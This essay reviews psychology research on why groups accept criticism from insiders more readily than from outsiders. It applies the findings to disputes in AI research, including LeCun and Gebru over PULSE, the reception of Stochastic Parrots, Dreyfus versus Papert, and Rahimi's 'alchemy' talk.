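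A critic's past conduct also matters. *Responses to Within-Group Criticism* (Tarrant and Campbell, 2007) reports two studies in which every critic was an insider, but some had followed one of the group's norms and others had broken it. Participants thought worse of norm-breakers who criticised the group than of conformists who did. But they also reacted more sensitively to norm-breakers who praised the group, so some of the hostility must have been a general dislike of norm-breakers.

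In the first of these studies, only participants who identified strongly with the group cared about the critic's record. But in the large studies, strength of identification mostly made no difference to how much people preferred insiders to outsiders. Perhaps committed members are stricter than others with their own side but no more hostile to outsiders, though a single study can't establish that.

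Length of service is another sign of commitment. In 2007 Hornsey and another team asked 187 health professionals to react to criticism of their hospital from someone who had worked there for either 3 weeks or 18 years. The same criticisms met more hostility when they came from the newcomer, according to *How Newcomers Can Influence Established Groups*, an account of the research on a psychology website.

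Three weeks is hardly long enough to learn how a hospital works, so the staff may have doubted the newcomer's knowledge rather than their commitment. The same problem affects Hornsey and Imani's finding about Australians with little experience of Australia. The experiment also compared only three weeks with 18 years, so it can't show whether people start to get the benefit of the doubt after six months or ten years.

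### Who else is listening

*Keeping it to Ourselves* (Elder, Sutton and Douglas, 2005) tested how people react when a critic of a group goes public instead of keeping the criticism in-house. In the first experiment, participants reacted worse to an outsider than to an insider when the criticism was private. When the critic was clearly addressing a large public audience, the difference disappeared.

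"Disappeared" needs some care here. A gap can fail to reach statistical significance in public without being reliably smaller than the gap in private, and it takes far more people to show that a gap has vanished than to show that it exists. Suppose there are *n* people in each condition and the standard deviation of their ratings is σ. Then:

standard error of one gap = σ√(2/*n*)

standard error of the difference between two gaps = σ√(4/*n*)

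Measuring the difference between the gaps as precisely as a single gap requires twice as many participants per condition. Because there are also four conditions instead of two, the whole study has to be four times as large. If the gap is half a standard deviation in private and zero in public, researchers need about 500 participants for an 80% chance of a significant result, compared with about 125 to detect the private gap alone. Thürmer and McCrea judged the classic studies too small even for the basic effect. Findings that something eliminates the effect therefore deserve less confidence than the effect itself.

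A large public audience usually includes outsiders, and their presence may matter more than the number of people. In their second experiment, Elder and colleagues used only insider critics and varied the size of the audience and who was in it. Participants were more sensitive to the criticism, and thought less of the speaker, when the audience consisted of outsiders. This may be why Adelman and Verkuyten found that it made no difference whether the poster in Gouda hung in a private window or a community centre. They had expected people to prefer the private window, but passers-by in the city could see the poster in either place.

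Hornsey (2005), in *Keeping it in-house*, reported three more experiments on insiders who criticise their group in front of outsiders. These critics aroused more negative feelings than critics who spoke only to fellow members. Participants also rated their personalities lower, thought they did more damage to the group, and considered their choice of audience less appropriate, although no single experiment showed all of these results. The experiments compared insiders only with other insiders, so they don't show whether an insider who goes public is received as badly as an outsider.

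In the third experiment, when a critic had spoken to outsiders rather than kept quiet in public, participants who identified moderately with the group agreed with the critic less and felt less friendly towards them. Surprisingly, participants who identified strongly with the group agreed with the critic just as much and felt friendlier towards them.

*Redefining Loyalty* (2026), a study of Republicans who supported Kamala Harris, describes two lines of earlier research that could explain this. According to one, people who identify strongly with a group are often harsher on deviant members, who threaten its image and cohesion. According to the other, they are also more likely to dissent when they think the group is violating its core values. A devoted member might therefore see a public critic as a traitor or an ally, depending on whether the complaint seems to be about something the group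 should care about.

Hornsey, Frederiks and two colleagues found in 2007 that people reported more negative feelings about an insider's criticism when they thought fellow members would see their answers, as Tan describes. In one experiment, with social science students, the gap between reactions to insiders and outsiders shrank only when the fellow members had relatively high status. Presumably some of these students wanted to look loyal in front of people who mattered to them, and minded the criticism less than they reported.

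### A group under attack

In *United we stand*, Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2010) gave Muslim Indonesians an extract from an interview criticising Muslims, which they attributed to either a Muslim or a Christian speaker. Half of the participants had first read an article about intense conflict between Muslims and Christians in Indonesia, and the other half a neutral article. Those who had read about the conflict were more negative about the Muslim critic and the critic's comments, and they no longer favoured the Muslim over the Christian.

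Adelman and Dasgupta (2018), in *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism*, found much the same in three experiments. Insiders' criticism was normally more persuasive than outsiders', but not when people felt their group was under threat.

The two teams disagree about why this happens. Adelman and Dasgupta concluded that threat makes people suspicious of the insider's motives, which fits the motive explanation of the overall effect. But in the Indonesian study, reading about conflict changed neither what participants thought of the critic's motives nor how far they agreed with the message. If that is right, participants who read about conflict liked the Muslim critic less even though they thought the critic as well-meaning and correct as the other participants did. They may have felt that a loyal Muslim would have waited for a better moment. Suspicion may also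 have risen by an amount the study was too small to detect.

Adelman and Dasgupta also found that reminding people of the importance of dissent and free speech made criticism more persuasive, even under high threat. This suggests that people under threat don't reject criticism automatically, and that a simple reminder can make them more open to it, at least for the length of an experiment.

Threats to the listener personally seem to work differently. In her experiments with groups based on dot-counting, Tan made some participants feel socially excluded or powerless. The other participants preferred the insider whether or not they saw the two groups as sharply distinct. Among those who felt excluded or powerless, the preference was stronger in people who saw the groups as sharply distinct. If this holds for real groups, how sharply people distinguish members from non-members matters most when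 they feel insecure.

### Traitors and black sheep

In the *black sheep effect*, people judge a deviant member of their own group more harshly than an equally deviant member of another group. This seems at first to contradict the intergroup sensitivity effect, because it might suggest that groups treat inside critics worse than outside ones.

In *When group members dissent*, Reiman and Killoran (2022) found both effects in the same experiments. Americans read about Robert C., either a Democrat or a Republican, who criticised one of the two parties in the first study and insulted it in the second. The studies had 637 and 647 participants, and the researchers registered their plans in advance.

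The effects can coexist because they involve different comparisons. For a Democratic reader, the results, from most to least negative, were:

1. a Republican who attacks Democrats
2. a Democrat who attacks Democrats
3. a Republican who attacks Republicans

The intergroup sensitivity effect is the gap between the first and second cases, which have the same target but different critics. The black sheep effect is the gap between the second and third, where both critics attack their own party. The disloyal Democrat is judged more harshly than the disloyal Republican, but less harshly than the Republican who attacks Democrats. Reiman and Killoran describe this as giving insiders "a degree of benefit of the doubt".

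The black sheep result may be partly due to simple agreement, because a Democrat who hears a Republican criticise Republicans will often think the criticism is correct.

Criticism aimed at the listener can also hurt more when it comes from the listener's own group. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* describes an experiment by Rösler and colleagues in which participants received feedback from individual members of their own group and another group. Each group then supposedly sent a summary saying that the feedback had been more negative than positive. The summary from participants' own group provoked a stronger emotional and defensive reaction, perhaps because people care more about what their own group thinks of them.

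### When outsiders get results

In the cases so far, insiders lost their advantage because their criticism was received less well. There is also some evidence that outsiders' criticism can work surprisingly well. Rabinovich and Morton (2010), in *Who says we are bad people?*, studied how people behave after criticism, and varied whether the critic blamed the group's failing on its character or its circumstances. For example, a critic of a country's environmental record can blame its people's weak green attitudes or a lack of facilities.

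In the first two studies, outside critics had more effect on behaviour when they blamed the group's character than when they blamed its circumstances, even though blaming circumstances sounds more polite. For insiders, it made no difference which they blamed. In the third study, which covered only outside critics, blaming character helped only if other outsiders could see how participants responded. Concern about the group's image statistically explained the difference.

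People who worry about what outsiders think of their group can try to prove a critic wrong by behaving well, even if they dislike the critic and reject the criticism. An outsider could therefore get worse ratings than an insider and still bring about a change. Most experiments on intergroup sensitivity would not detect this change because they measure ratings. But Rabinovich and Morton's main finding compares two kinds of outside criticism, so it doesn't show that outsiders are more effective than insiders. The third study also suggests that people who act to protect their group's image may stop when nobody is watching.

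Ma's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *Responding to Group-Directed Criticism*, also suggests that concern for the group's image affects how members respond to criticism. The main experiment, with 457 participants, varied who the critic was, whether the criticism was accurate and whether outsiders were present. Ma reports null effects of the critic's group membership, which is unusual in this literature, and argues that the setting and the message deserve more attention. Threats to the group's public image could also lead members to try to fix the problem the critic raised.

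### What to expect in a scientific field

If these findings carry over to machine learning researchers, the critic with the best chance of a hearing would be a colleague who has been in the field for years, reviews its papers, follows its customs and raises the complaint at a workshop. A first-year doctoral student with the same complaint would do worse, and so would a researcher who has left for a campaigning organisation and now refers to people in the field as "they". If people treat weakly attached members as outsiders, that researcher might do little better than a journalist, even with a long list of publications.

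Insiders who criticize the field publicly should meet some resistance from colleagues, especially if they do it in a newspaper or before a parliamentary committee, where the audience is mostly outsiders. The experiments suggest that much of this resistance would be directed at the critic and the choice of venue, but the results are less consistent on whether colleagues would also agree less with the criticism. Some colleagues who privately accept much of the complaint would therefore probably still say that the critic was unfair to the field or should have spoken to them first. The same article should also be received worse when politicians are threatening to restrict the field's work than in a quiet year.

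There are reasons to doubt that scientists would behave this way. Researchers post their papers and talks publicly online, so speaking to colleagues is hard to separate from speaking to outsiders. Scientists are also supposed to value dissent. If an experimenter's reminder about free speech can make criticism more persuasive to people under threat, years of scientific training might do the same. But researchers, like other people, could praise criticism in general and still resent it in particular cases.

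The public record is also a biased source for testing these predictions. Researchers who answer a critic on social media do so in front of colleagues, some of them senior, and the experiments suggest that this makes people harsher on insiders than they are in private. Public replies may therefore make the field look less tolerant of its own critics than it is. There is also rarely a similar case involving an outsider to compare them with. Ali Rahimi, an established researcher, drew a hostile reply after criticising the field in a talk at its leading conference in 2017, but we can learn little about the intergroup sensitivity effect from that reply unless we can estimate how the same audience would have treated an outsider who gave the same talk.

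## Criticism from AI ethicists and the question of who belongs to the field

Experimenters can tell participants in a single line whether a critic is Australian or foreign, but AI ethicists are harder to classify as insiders or outsiders to machine learning. Some have computer science doctorates and jobs at large AI laboratories but study questions that many of their colleagues consider peripheral. Others come from neighbouring subjects such as linguistics but review machine learning papers. When researchers reject such a critic's claims, it isn't obvious that they are rejecting an outsider.

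Researchers also argue about who belongs to the field. Sociologists use the term *boundary work* for efforts to define what counts as real science in a field and who may speak for it. In *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, Tao and Varshney (2021) used this idea to predict how machine learning researchers would treat work on bias and discrimination.

The word "insider" can mean someone who belongs to the community under study, or someone from a group that has long dominated the profession. A Black woman who studies why face recognition fails more often on Black women is an insider in the first sense, because she has experience that most of her colleagues lack. But few Black women have worked in computer science, so she may have little standing in the field, however good her technical skills are.

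Tao and Varshney expected a dispute over whether experience of discrimination counts as a source of scientific knowledge. Mainstream researchers could exclude work based on such experience from machine learning (*expulsion*) or broaden their idea of machine learning to include it (*expansion*).

A woman with fifty machine learning papers is an insider critic by the psychologists' definition, even if few women work in the field. But listeners react to whether they perceive a critic as a member, so they could still treat a researcher who doesn't look like a typical colleague as an outsider.

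### Who writes about machine learning and society

To find out who does this research, Tao and Varshney downloaded the records of arXiv, the site where most machine learning researchers post their papers, in September 2020. They found 71,605 machine learning papers, of which 1,077, or 1.5%, were also tagged "computers and society".

The papers had 103,094 authors, of whom 3,634 had posted at least one paper tagged as being about society. Nearly half of those 3,634 (1,730) had also posted machine learning papers without that tag, so they were ordinary machine learning researchers for at least part of their time. The share would be lower among AI ethicists in general, because the count leaves out scholars who never tag their work as machine learning.

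Tao and Varshney then estimated each author's gender and race from their name. The table gives the average scores, which work roughly like proportions.

| Authors' machine learning papers | Male | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on society | 0.791 | 0.370 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.497 |
| Some on society | 0.777 | 0.367 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.504 |
| Only on society | 0.726 | 0.266 | 0.071 | 0.097 | 0.566 |

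They conclude that women, Black people and Hispanic people are more likely to work on the social side of machine learning. The result for women is fairly clear, although about three-quarters of the authors who write only on society appear to be men. The racial result is weaker because the scores in each row add up to 1, so a lower Asian score means higher scores for the other groups combined. When the Asian scores are left out, the Black share rises from about 9.0% in the top row to 9.7% in the bottom row, and the Hispanic share rises from 12.2% to 13.2%. Roughly two-thirds of the rise in both groups' original scores comes from the lower Asian share.

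Names are also a poor guide to race. The software was trained on the US census and Florida's voter register, but the authors come from all over the world. Tao and Varshney warn that it confuses Hispanic people with white southern Europeans in particular.

### LeCun and Gebru, June 2020

Tao and Varshney tested their predictions on a Twitter dispute from a few months earlier. Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, collected the main posts in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), which The Gradient published.

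On 19 June 2020, a Twitter user announced a demonstration of PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. PULSE uses an image generator called StyleGAN to search for a face that would match the photograph when blurred, but it can't recover the original face. The next day, another user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face.

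Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, wrote, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." StyleGAN had learned from mostly white faces, and LeCun said that if the same system learned from a Senegalese dataset, everyone would look African.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was sick of this framing and that the harms of machine learning went beyond dataset bias. She told LeCun to listen to people from marginalised communities and pointed him to a tutorial she and Emily Denton had just given at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. LeCun also said that engineers should worry more than researchers about biased data, because bias does more damage in a product than in a paper.

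On 22 June, LeCun posted a 17-part thread. He said he had never claimed that data was the only cause of bias, and listed others, including the model's design and how people use it. But he thought data was clearly the cause in PULSE's case. He ended by asking for a non-emotional discussion in which nobody assumed bad intent. Gebru answered that she had better things to do, and LeCun said he was sad that she wouldn't discuss the substance.

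Many colleagues sided with Gebru on the technical point. Charles Isbell, a machine learning researcher, noted that algorithms have biases beyond those in the data, and Maxim Raginsky called LeCun's emphasis on data a bold assertion that needed proof. In a VentureBeat column sharply critical of LeCun, Khari Johnson reported that Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, had also urged people to recognise that bias goes beyond data. Others objected to LeCun's manner, saying that he had lectured an expert on her own subject and told a Black woman to control her emotions. LeCun's defenders thought that he was arguing in good faith and that a mob had misrepresented him.

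On 25 June, LeCun wrote that he admired Gebru's work and was sorry that his way of communicating had become the story. Gebru replied that it had done so because it was part of a pattern of marginalisation. Three days later, LeCun left Twitter, asking everyone to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020).

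"Outsider" is a poor description of Gebru here. She was a research scientist at Google with a Stanford background in computer vision, and CVPR's organisers had called her tutorial required viewing. She also described herself as an insider, saying in one reply that this was "us trying to educate people in our own community". Tao and Varshney call her an outsider to machine learning overall, but they mean that Black women are rare in the field and have little power in it.

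On the narrower subject of fairness, LeCun looked like the outsider. One critic told him he had taken a position that wasn't rightfully his, which sounds much like the rule against criticising other people's groups.

### What caused the bias in PULSE

The answer to the technical question partly supports both sides. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) tested PULSE on cats and dogs, which are less contentious categories than race. When 80% of the training pictures were dogs, PULSE turned 80% of cats into dogs but only 2% of dogs into cats. A population that was 80% dogs would therefore come out as about 94% dogs.

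Jalal and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. Suppose that even the most cat-like blurred picture is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. Since dogs are four times as common, the probability that the picture shows a dog is still

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

An algorithm that always chooses the more likely animal will draw a dog every time. If it chose at random according to the probabilities, it would draw a cat from a third of the most cat-like pictures. Over the whole population, this method should turn as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats. Because there are fewer cats, each cat would still be four times as likely as a dog to come out as the wrong animal, but with PULSE it was forty times as likely.

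So the algorithm made the imbalance in the data much worse, as LeCun's critics had said it could. But when Jalal and colleagues made cats the majority, PULSE turned 98% of dogs into cats, just as one would expect from LeCun's remark about Senegal.

Evidence on faces is also mixed. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) reports that PULSE changed the apparent race of 76.4% of Black faces, 34.3% of Asian faces and 0.5% of white faces. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann got more non-white faces from the Obama picture by searching the same StyleGAN model differently. But according to the newsletter item *Image Resolution in Black and White*, when PULSE's creators trained it on more diverse data, its accuracy with respect to race rose to between 79% and 90%.

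None of this settles Gebru's larger complaint. LeCun was explaining why one program produced white faces, but Gebru was talking about the harms of machine learning, which also depend on who uses a system and on whom. A perfectly balanced face recognition system could still help a government track a minority.

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) responded constructively in a revised version of *PULSE*, discussing several possible sources of the bias, including their own search method. They also added a model card, a standard summary of a model's uses and limits that Gebru had helped to invent. This was a small case of expansion, since the team adopted an ethicist's tool as part of ordinary technical practice.

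### The reception of "Stochastic Parrots"

Gebru's next dispute cost her her job. She had asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether there were any papers on the drawbacks of ever larger language models, and the two ended up writing one with colleagues from linguistics and machine learning. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that:

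- training such models uses a lot of energy, and the people whom climate change hurts most are the least likely to benefit
- text from the internet overrepresents the views of dominant groups, and datasets have grown too large for anyone to document properly
- language models learn only the form of language and have no access to its meaning, but people read meaning into their output

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a "stochastic parrot" as a system that strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. The paper asks researchers to weigh the costs before building a model and to collect only as much data as they can document.

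Google's managers objected to a draft before publication. According to Tao and Varshney, Dean and another manager, Megan Kacholia, complained that it favoured a decolonial perspective over technical analysis and left out methods for reducing bias. Gebru resisted withdrawing the paper or removing the Google authors' names. She left the company in December 2020; she said she was fired, while Google said she resigned. Bender said that calling such scholarship political or unscientific was gatekeeping to preserve science for the privileged. Tao and Varshney consider the episode an attempt at expulsion.

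That fits part of what happened, but reviewers also ordinarily make requests like the one to discuss existing remedies. Google also had a reason to dislike the paper, whoever wrote it, because the company was building the kind of model the paper criticised.

Yoav Goldberg, a natural language processing researcher, did not have the stake that a Google manager would have. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed most of the Stochastic Parrots paper and urged people to read it, but made two objections. He thought size was the wrong target, since a small model can also waste energy, learn from bad data and repeat slurs. He also thought the paper presented a North American, left-leaning view of how models should behave as though it were the only one. Someone who studies political speech, for example, may want a model that reproduces language as people use it, including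 insults.

In a reply underneath, one reader argued that size does matter, because larger models are harder to interpret and fewer people can afford to study them. Another pointed out that nobody asks researchers who assume that bigger is better to declare that assumption, so demanding this only of the critics puts a minority view at a disadvantage. The same reader thought Goldberg's complaint about politics had no bearing on whether the paper's arguments were sound.

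The paper split natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers, and several remembered having to choose a side. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India thought some of Bender's points were valuable, but disliked how the whole community had organised itself for and against the paper.

Here too, the labels "insider" and "outsider" can be reversed. Bender became president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body, in 2024. Sam Bowman, who was at New York University during the dispute and later joined Anthropic, recalled that academics had seen the company researchers building ever larger models as the outsiders. Yet in slides from a talk, Bender (2024) calls herself a linguist living in "machine-learning land", where people devalue knowledge of language. She was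 a senior member of the computational linguistics community but felt like an outsider in machine learning, which was rapidly absorbing her field.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The parrot is now one of the best-known metaphors in AI, and critics and researchers still argue over it. In March 2025, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had led a well-known paper on signs of general intelligence in language models. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said it is an extraordinary claim that models understand language, and that nobody can check the extraordinary evidence it needs while companies hide their training data. Bubeck, who called the models both parrot and spark, replied that they had gone from school mathematics to problems no human can solve alone. But he agreed that benchmarks don't demonstrate understanding, and said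 people should judge by probing a model themselves.

Bender has not softened her position. She told an audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", according to *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* in the student newspaper The Student Life. She may mean that nothing in the model aims at truth, which is a philosophical claim still open to debate. But if she means that models are no more reliable than guessing, the claim is false, and researchers have good reason to reject it whoever makes it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style article, Bender (2026) also argues that the term "artificial intelligence" began as marketing and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies.

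Other critics are less united. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) describe a split between those who use the parrot metaphor to dismiss the models and those who soften their criticism as the models improve. They think both groups overlook who is worse off when the models work. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, complains that the metaphor combines several claims, some already refuted, which lets people keep using it without saying which claim they mean.

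Gebru now focuses on corporate power. In October 2026, she told the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) that companies shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by saying a model got out of control. A month later, in Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she discussed environmental damage from data centres and companies' talk of superintelligence. The host introduced her as a renowned computer scientist, so six years after leaving Google she still had an insider's credentials, at least for a general audience.

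### Resistance or disagreement

These disputes can be read as resistance to people whom the field saw as outsiders. LeCun explained the basics of dataset bias to an expert on it, and Google's managers reportedly objected to a perspective from outside technical research. Some onlookers also doubted the critics' motives. One commenter under Synced's article wrote that LeCun wanted to improve the technology while Gebru only pointed out its flaws, in effect judging her criticism unconstructive. This was unfair, because the PULSE team had just adopted her model cards. But anyone can comment on a news site, so the remark is weak evidence of what machine learning researchers thought.

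People may instead have disagreed about causes and evidence. Goldberg's statements fit this reading well. In June 2020 he contradicted LeCun, posting that some systems are biased whatever the data and that others amplify small biases. Seven months later he criticised Gebru's paper for focusing on size. Dean also publicly agreed with Gebru in June and opposed her paper in December. Her membership of the field hadn't changed in between, though the later dispute involved Dean's own company.

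People's views did not follow their disciplines either. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, told Quanta Magazine that he had given logic questions to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to try to show that it was a party trick. After repeated attempts, he had to admit to his group that it was much more than that.

Isbell, Goldberg and Raginsky made much the same technical point to LeCun as Gebru did, which is the closest thing available to a controlled comparison. LeCun didn't concede to them either, which suggests that he disagreed with the point itself. He asked only Gebru to be less emotional, but her posts were also angrier than theirs. If he did treat her worse, prejudice against Black women could explain it without the intergroup sensitivity effect. Gebru differed from the three men in race, gender or both, as well as in tone and specialty, so the exchange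 can't show which difference mattered.

Researchers who are undoubtedly insiders have also met hostility over similar findings. In late 2023, the computer scientist Yejin Choi reported that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication when the numbers had three or four digits. People who had done no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly, which she said had never happened to her before. She thought they reacted almost as if she had hurt their baby.

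## Complaints about hype from philosophers, journalists and the field's own researchers

People inside and outside AI research have complained about hype for sixty years, often in similar terms, so these complaints are easier to compare than those about bias. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy and drew a long memo accusing him of incompetence. In 2017, Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, made the same comparison about machine learning at the field's leading conference and received an ovation.

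The intergroup sensitivity effect predicts this, but the two men meant different things by "alchemy" and spoke to different audiences. The AI researchers of 1965 mostly wrote programs that followed explicit rules, and few of them would count as machine learning researchers today.

### Dreyfus and Papert

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT. His brother Stuart worked at RAND, a research organisation in California, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to assess the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (Brey, 2001). Dreyfus presented his assessment in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

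Dreyfus spent much of the paper checking claims against results. In 1957, Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Two years before that deadline, Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. One leading researcher had praised a geometry program, saying it had found a proof that great mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof showed that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

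Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who got mercury out of what looked like dirt and so spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He thought early success on easy problems with explicit rules had encouraged AI researchers in the same way. He argued that chess and ordinary language depend on human abilities that digital computers can't have, such as tolerating ambiguity, and that real progress would need a different kind of machine.

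He was also rude. He accused Newell, Simon and a colleague of keeping quiet while others exaggerated what their chess program could do, and said continued optimism bordered on self-delusion.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, answered Dreyfus at length in a memo marked as a draft. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) mixes three kinds of reply.

Some replies to outside critics correct facts. Papert pointed out that Dreyfus relied almost entirely on early experiments and had missed newer programs. One of these, by Richard Greenblatt, had since beaten Dreyfus at chess. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a single comment, Dreyfus's remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. He was right about that sentence, although his theory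 did imply that chess programs wouldn't get much better.

Papert also attacked the argument. Dreyfus had put draughts among the activities that computers can handle and chess among those they mostly can't. Papert replied that the two games differ only in degree. If a player has about 30 legal moves per turn in chess and 7 in draughts, a program that looks six moves ahead must consider this many sequences:

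chess: 30⁶ = 729,000,000

draughts: 7⁶ = 117,649

Searching as far ahead in chess as in draughts takes about 6,200 times as much work, which a computer 6,200 times as fast as the old one could do in the same time. Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade and never asked what a bigger one could do.

The rest of the memo concerns Dreyfus's standing. Papert wrote that Dreyfus knew nothing about the technical issues, titled one section "The Amateur Scientist Syndrome", and said that his Aunt Agatha held the same opinions and expressed them just as well. He also suspected Dreyfus's motives, and had some reason to, because Dreyfus had written that intelligent machines would embarrass philosophers of his school. The memo is a clear example of boundary work, since Papert was arguing about who is qualified to discuss what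 computers can do.

Prejudice against an outsider doesn't fully explain Papert's response. He gave many examples of Dreyfus's factual errors, and it is reasonable to conclude that a critic who keeps getting the facts wrong doesn't know the subject. But Papert also enjoyed himself, apologising for bringing up the lost chess game and saying he found it irresistible. He had other reasons to be angry, too. Dreyfus had questioned Simon's honesty, and popular magazines had gleefully repeated the story about the ten-year-old.

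Dreyfus had admirers among people who knew the technology. Papert noted with irritation that Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary for machine translation, called Dreyfus's analysis "penetrating". The sociologist Harry Collins also defends Dreyfus in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* (2021). Collins distinguishes productive criticism, which tries to change practitioners' minds in terms they accept, from criticism meant to win over an outside audience. He counts Dreyfus as a productive critic, and adds that the way researchers received some such critics shows that constructive criticism is not always tolerated.

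Dreyfus and Papert were both partly right. A computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction, so Dreyfus was right to doubt the timetable. He was wrong about the limits of digital computers, which now play chess far better than any human, translate well and prove important new theorems. Greater computing power was a large part of the reason, which fits Papert's argument. But the systems that translate well learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules, which is closer to what Dreyfus thought intelligence required.

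### A harsh critic from inside

The AI researcher Drew McDermott was about as rude as Dreyfus had been. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that his colleagues fooled themselves with the names they gave their programs. A researcher might call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", and then everyone, starting with the researcher, would assume that the program understood something. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anybody could still be convinced. The passage also appears in *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

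McDermott blamed a loss of self-discipline. Paine (2009), in a short appreciation with the same title as the paper, explains that McDermott thought hacker culture and the need to explore weird ideas had together crippled that discipline. McDermott admitted at the end of his paper that he had been very harsh. He said most AI researchers were responsible people who did good work, but that saying anything good about anyone was "beyond the scope of this paper".

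McDermott published his paper in the bulletin of SIGART, the society of AI researchers whose newsletter had printed the game Dreyfus lost. Later researchers have been fond of the paper. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, borrowed its phrase "wishful mnemonics" for one of the fallacies in her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. However, the paper's later popularity isn't a fair measure of how colleagues reacted in 1976, and insider critiques that were resented and then forgotten don't get quoted.

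McDermott's complaint was also easier to accept than Dreyfus's. An AI researcher who agreed with McDermott had to choose more modest names, while one who agreed with Dreyfus had to give up most of what the field was trying to do.

### Rahimi and LeCun

Rahimi made the comparison in his acceptance speech after the NeurIPS conference, then known as NIPS, gave its test of time award to a 2007 paper he wrote with Benjamin Recht. He said that machine learning had become alchemy, meaning that researchers relied on tricks that worked well but that they barely understood. Science magazine later reported that he received a 40-second ovation. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, called the speech "a rare critical talk" in a post that PennNETS (2017), a University of Pennsylvania engineering programme, shared.

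In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun called the charge of alchemy insulting, but he set the insult aside and said the charge was wrong. He argued mainly that it is normal for a technology to work before anyone can explain it, since people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics and steam engines before they had thermodynamics.

LeCun also thought the talk was dangerous. Machine learning researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training them would converge on a good solution. They turned to methods with better theory, although neural networks often worked better in practice. LeCun feared that talk of alchemy would encourage the same mistake, which he compared to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

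Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, said that people had misunderstood them. By rigour they mainly meant better experiments, and they weren't asking for more theorems or for the field to slow down. They said they had used "alchemy" to describe a method that produces practical results, not as a pejorative. This is a little hard to believe, since most people use the word as an insult, and it was reasonable for LeCun to take it as one.

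They also corrected some mistakes. One of their examples of fragile methods involved Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks. Adam has a setting called β₂, usually 0.999, and at step *t* of training it divides by

1 − β₂ᵗ

A change in how the software rounded numbers had turned 0.999 into 1, which made the Adam algorithm divide by zero. A colleague pointed out that this was an ordinary software bug, not evidence of a weakness in the algorithm. Another colleague questioned a number in a different example, and Rahimi and Recht confirmed that a more realistic value gave similar behaviour. They also regretted that Rahimi had left out a sentence praising batch normalisation, a technique he had criticised, because of stage fright.

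Rahimi's talk and Dreyfus's paper both contained errors. Rahimi thanked the colleagues who told him about his, whereas Papert treated Dreyfus's as proof that Dreyfus should not be writing about computers. Rahimi's membership in the field may explain part of this difference. But his mistakes affected a few slides, and Papert thought Dreyfus's ran through the whole paper.

LeCun and Papert also wanted different things from their critics. LeCun told Rahimi to "fix it" by working on the theory of deep learning, and mentioned a workshop he was helping to organise on the subject. He was sarcastic about "1957-style random feature methods", the kind that had just won Rahimi the prize, but he never suggested that Rahimi was unqualified. Papert wanted Dreyfus either to learn some computer science or to keep quiet about technical matters.

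### The same word in 2023

LeCun also reacted to a later critic, which allows a rough comparison of how the same person responds to different critics. In VentureBeat's *Today's AI is not science, it's alchemy*, the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert said that AI had become a kind of alchemy and, as such, a political project. He thought the people building it believed they were doing something magical.

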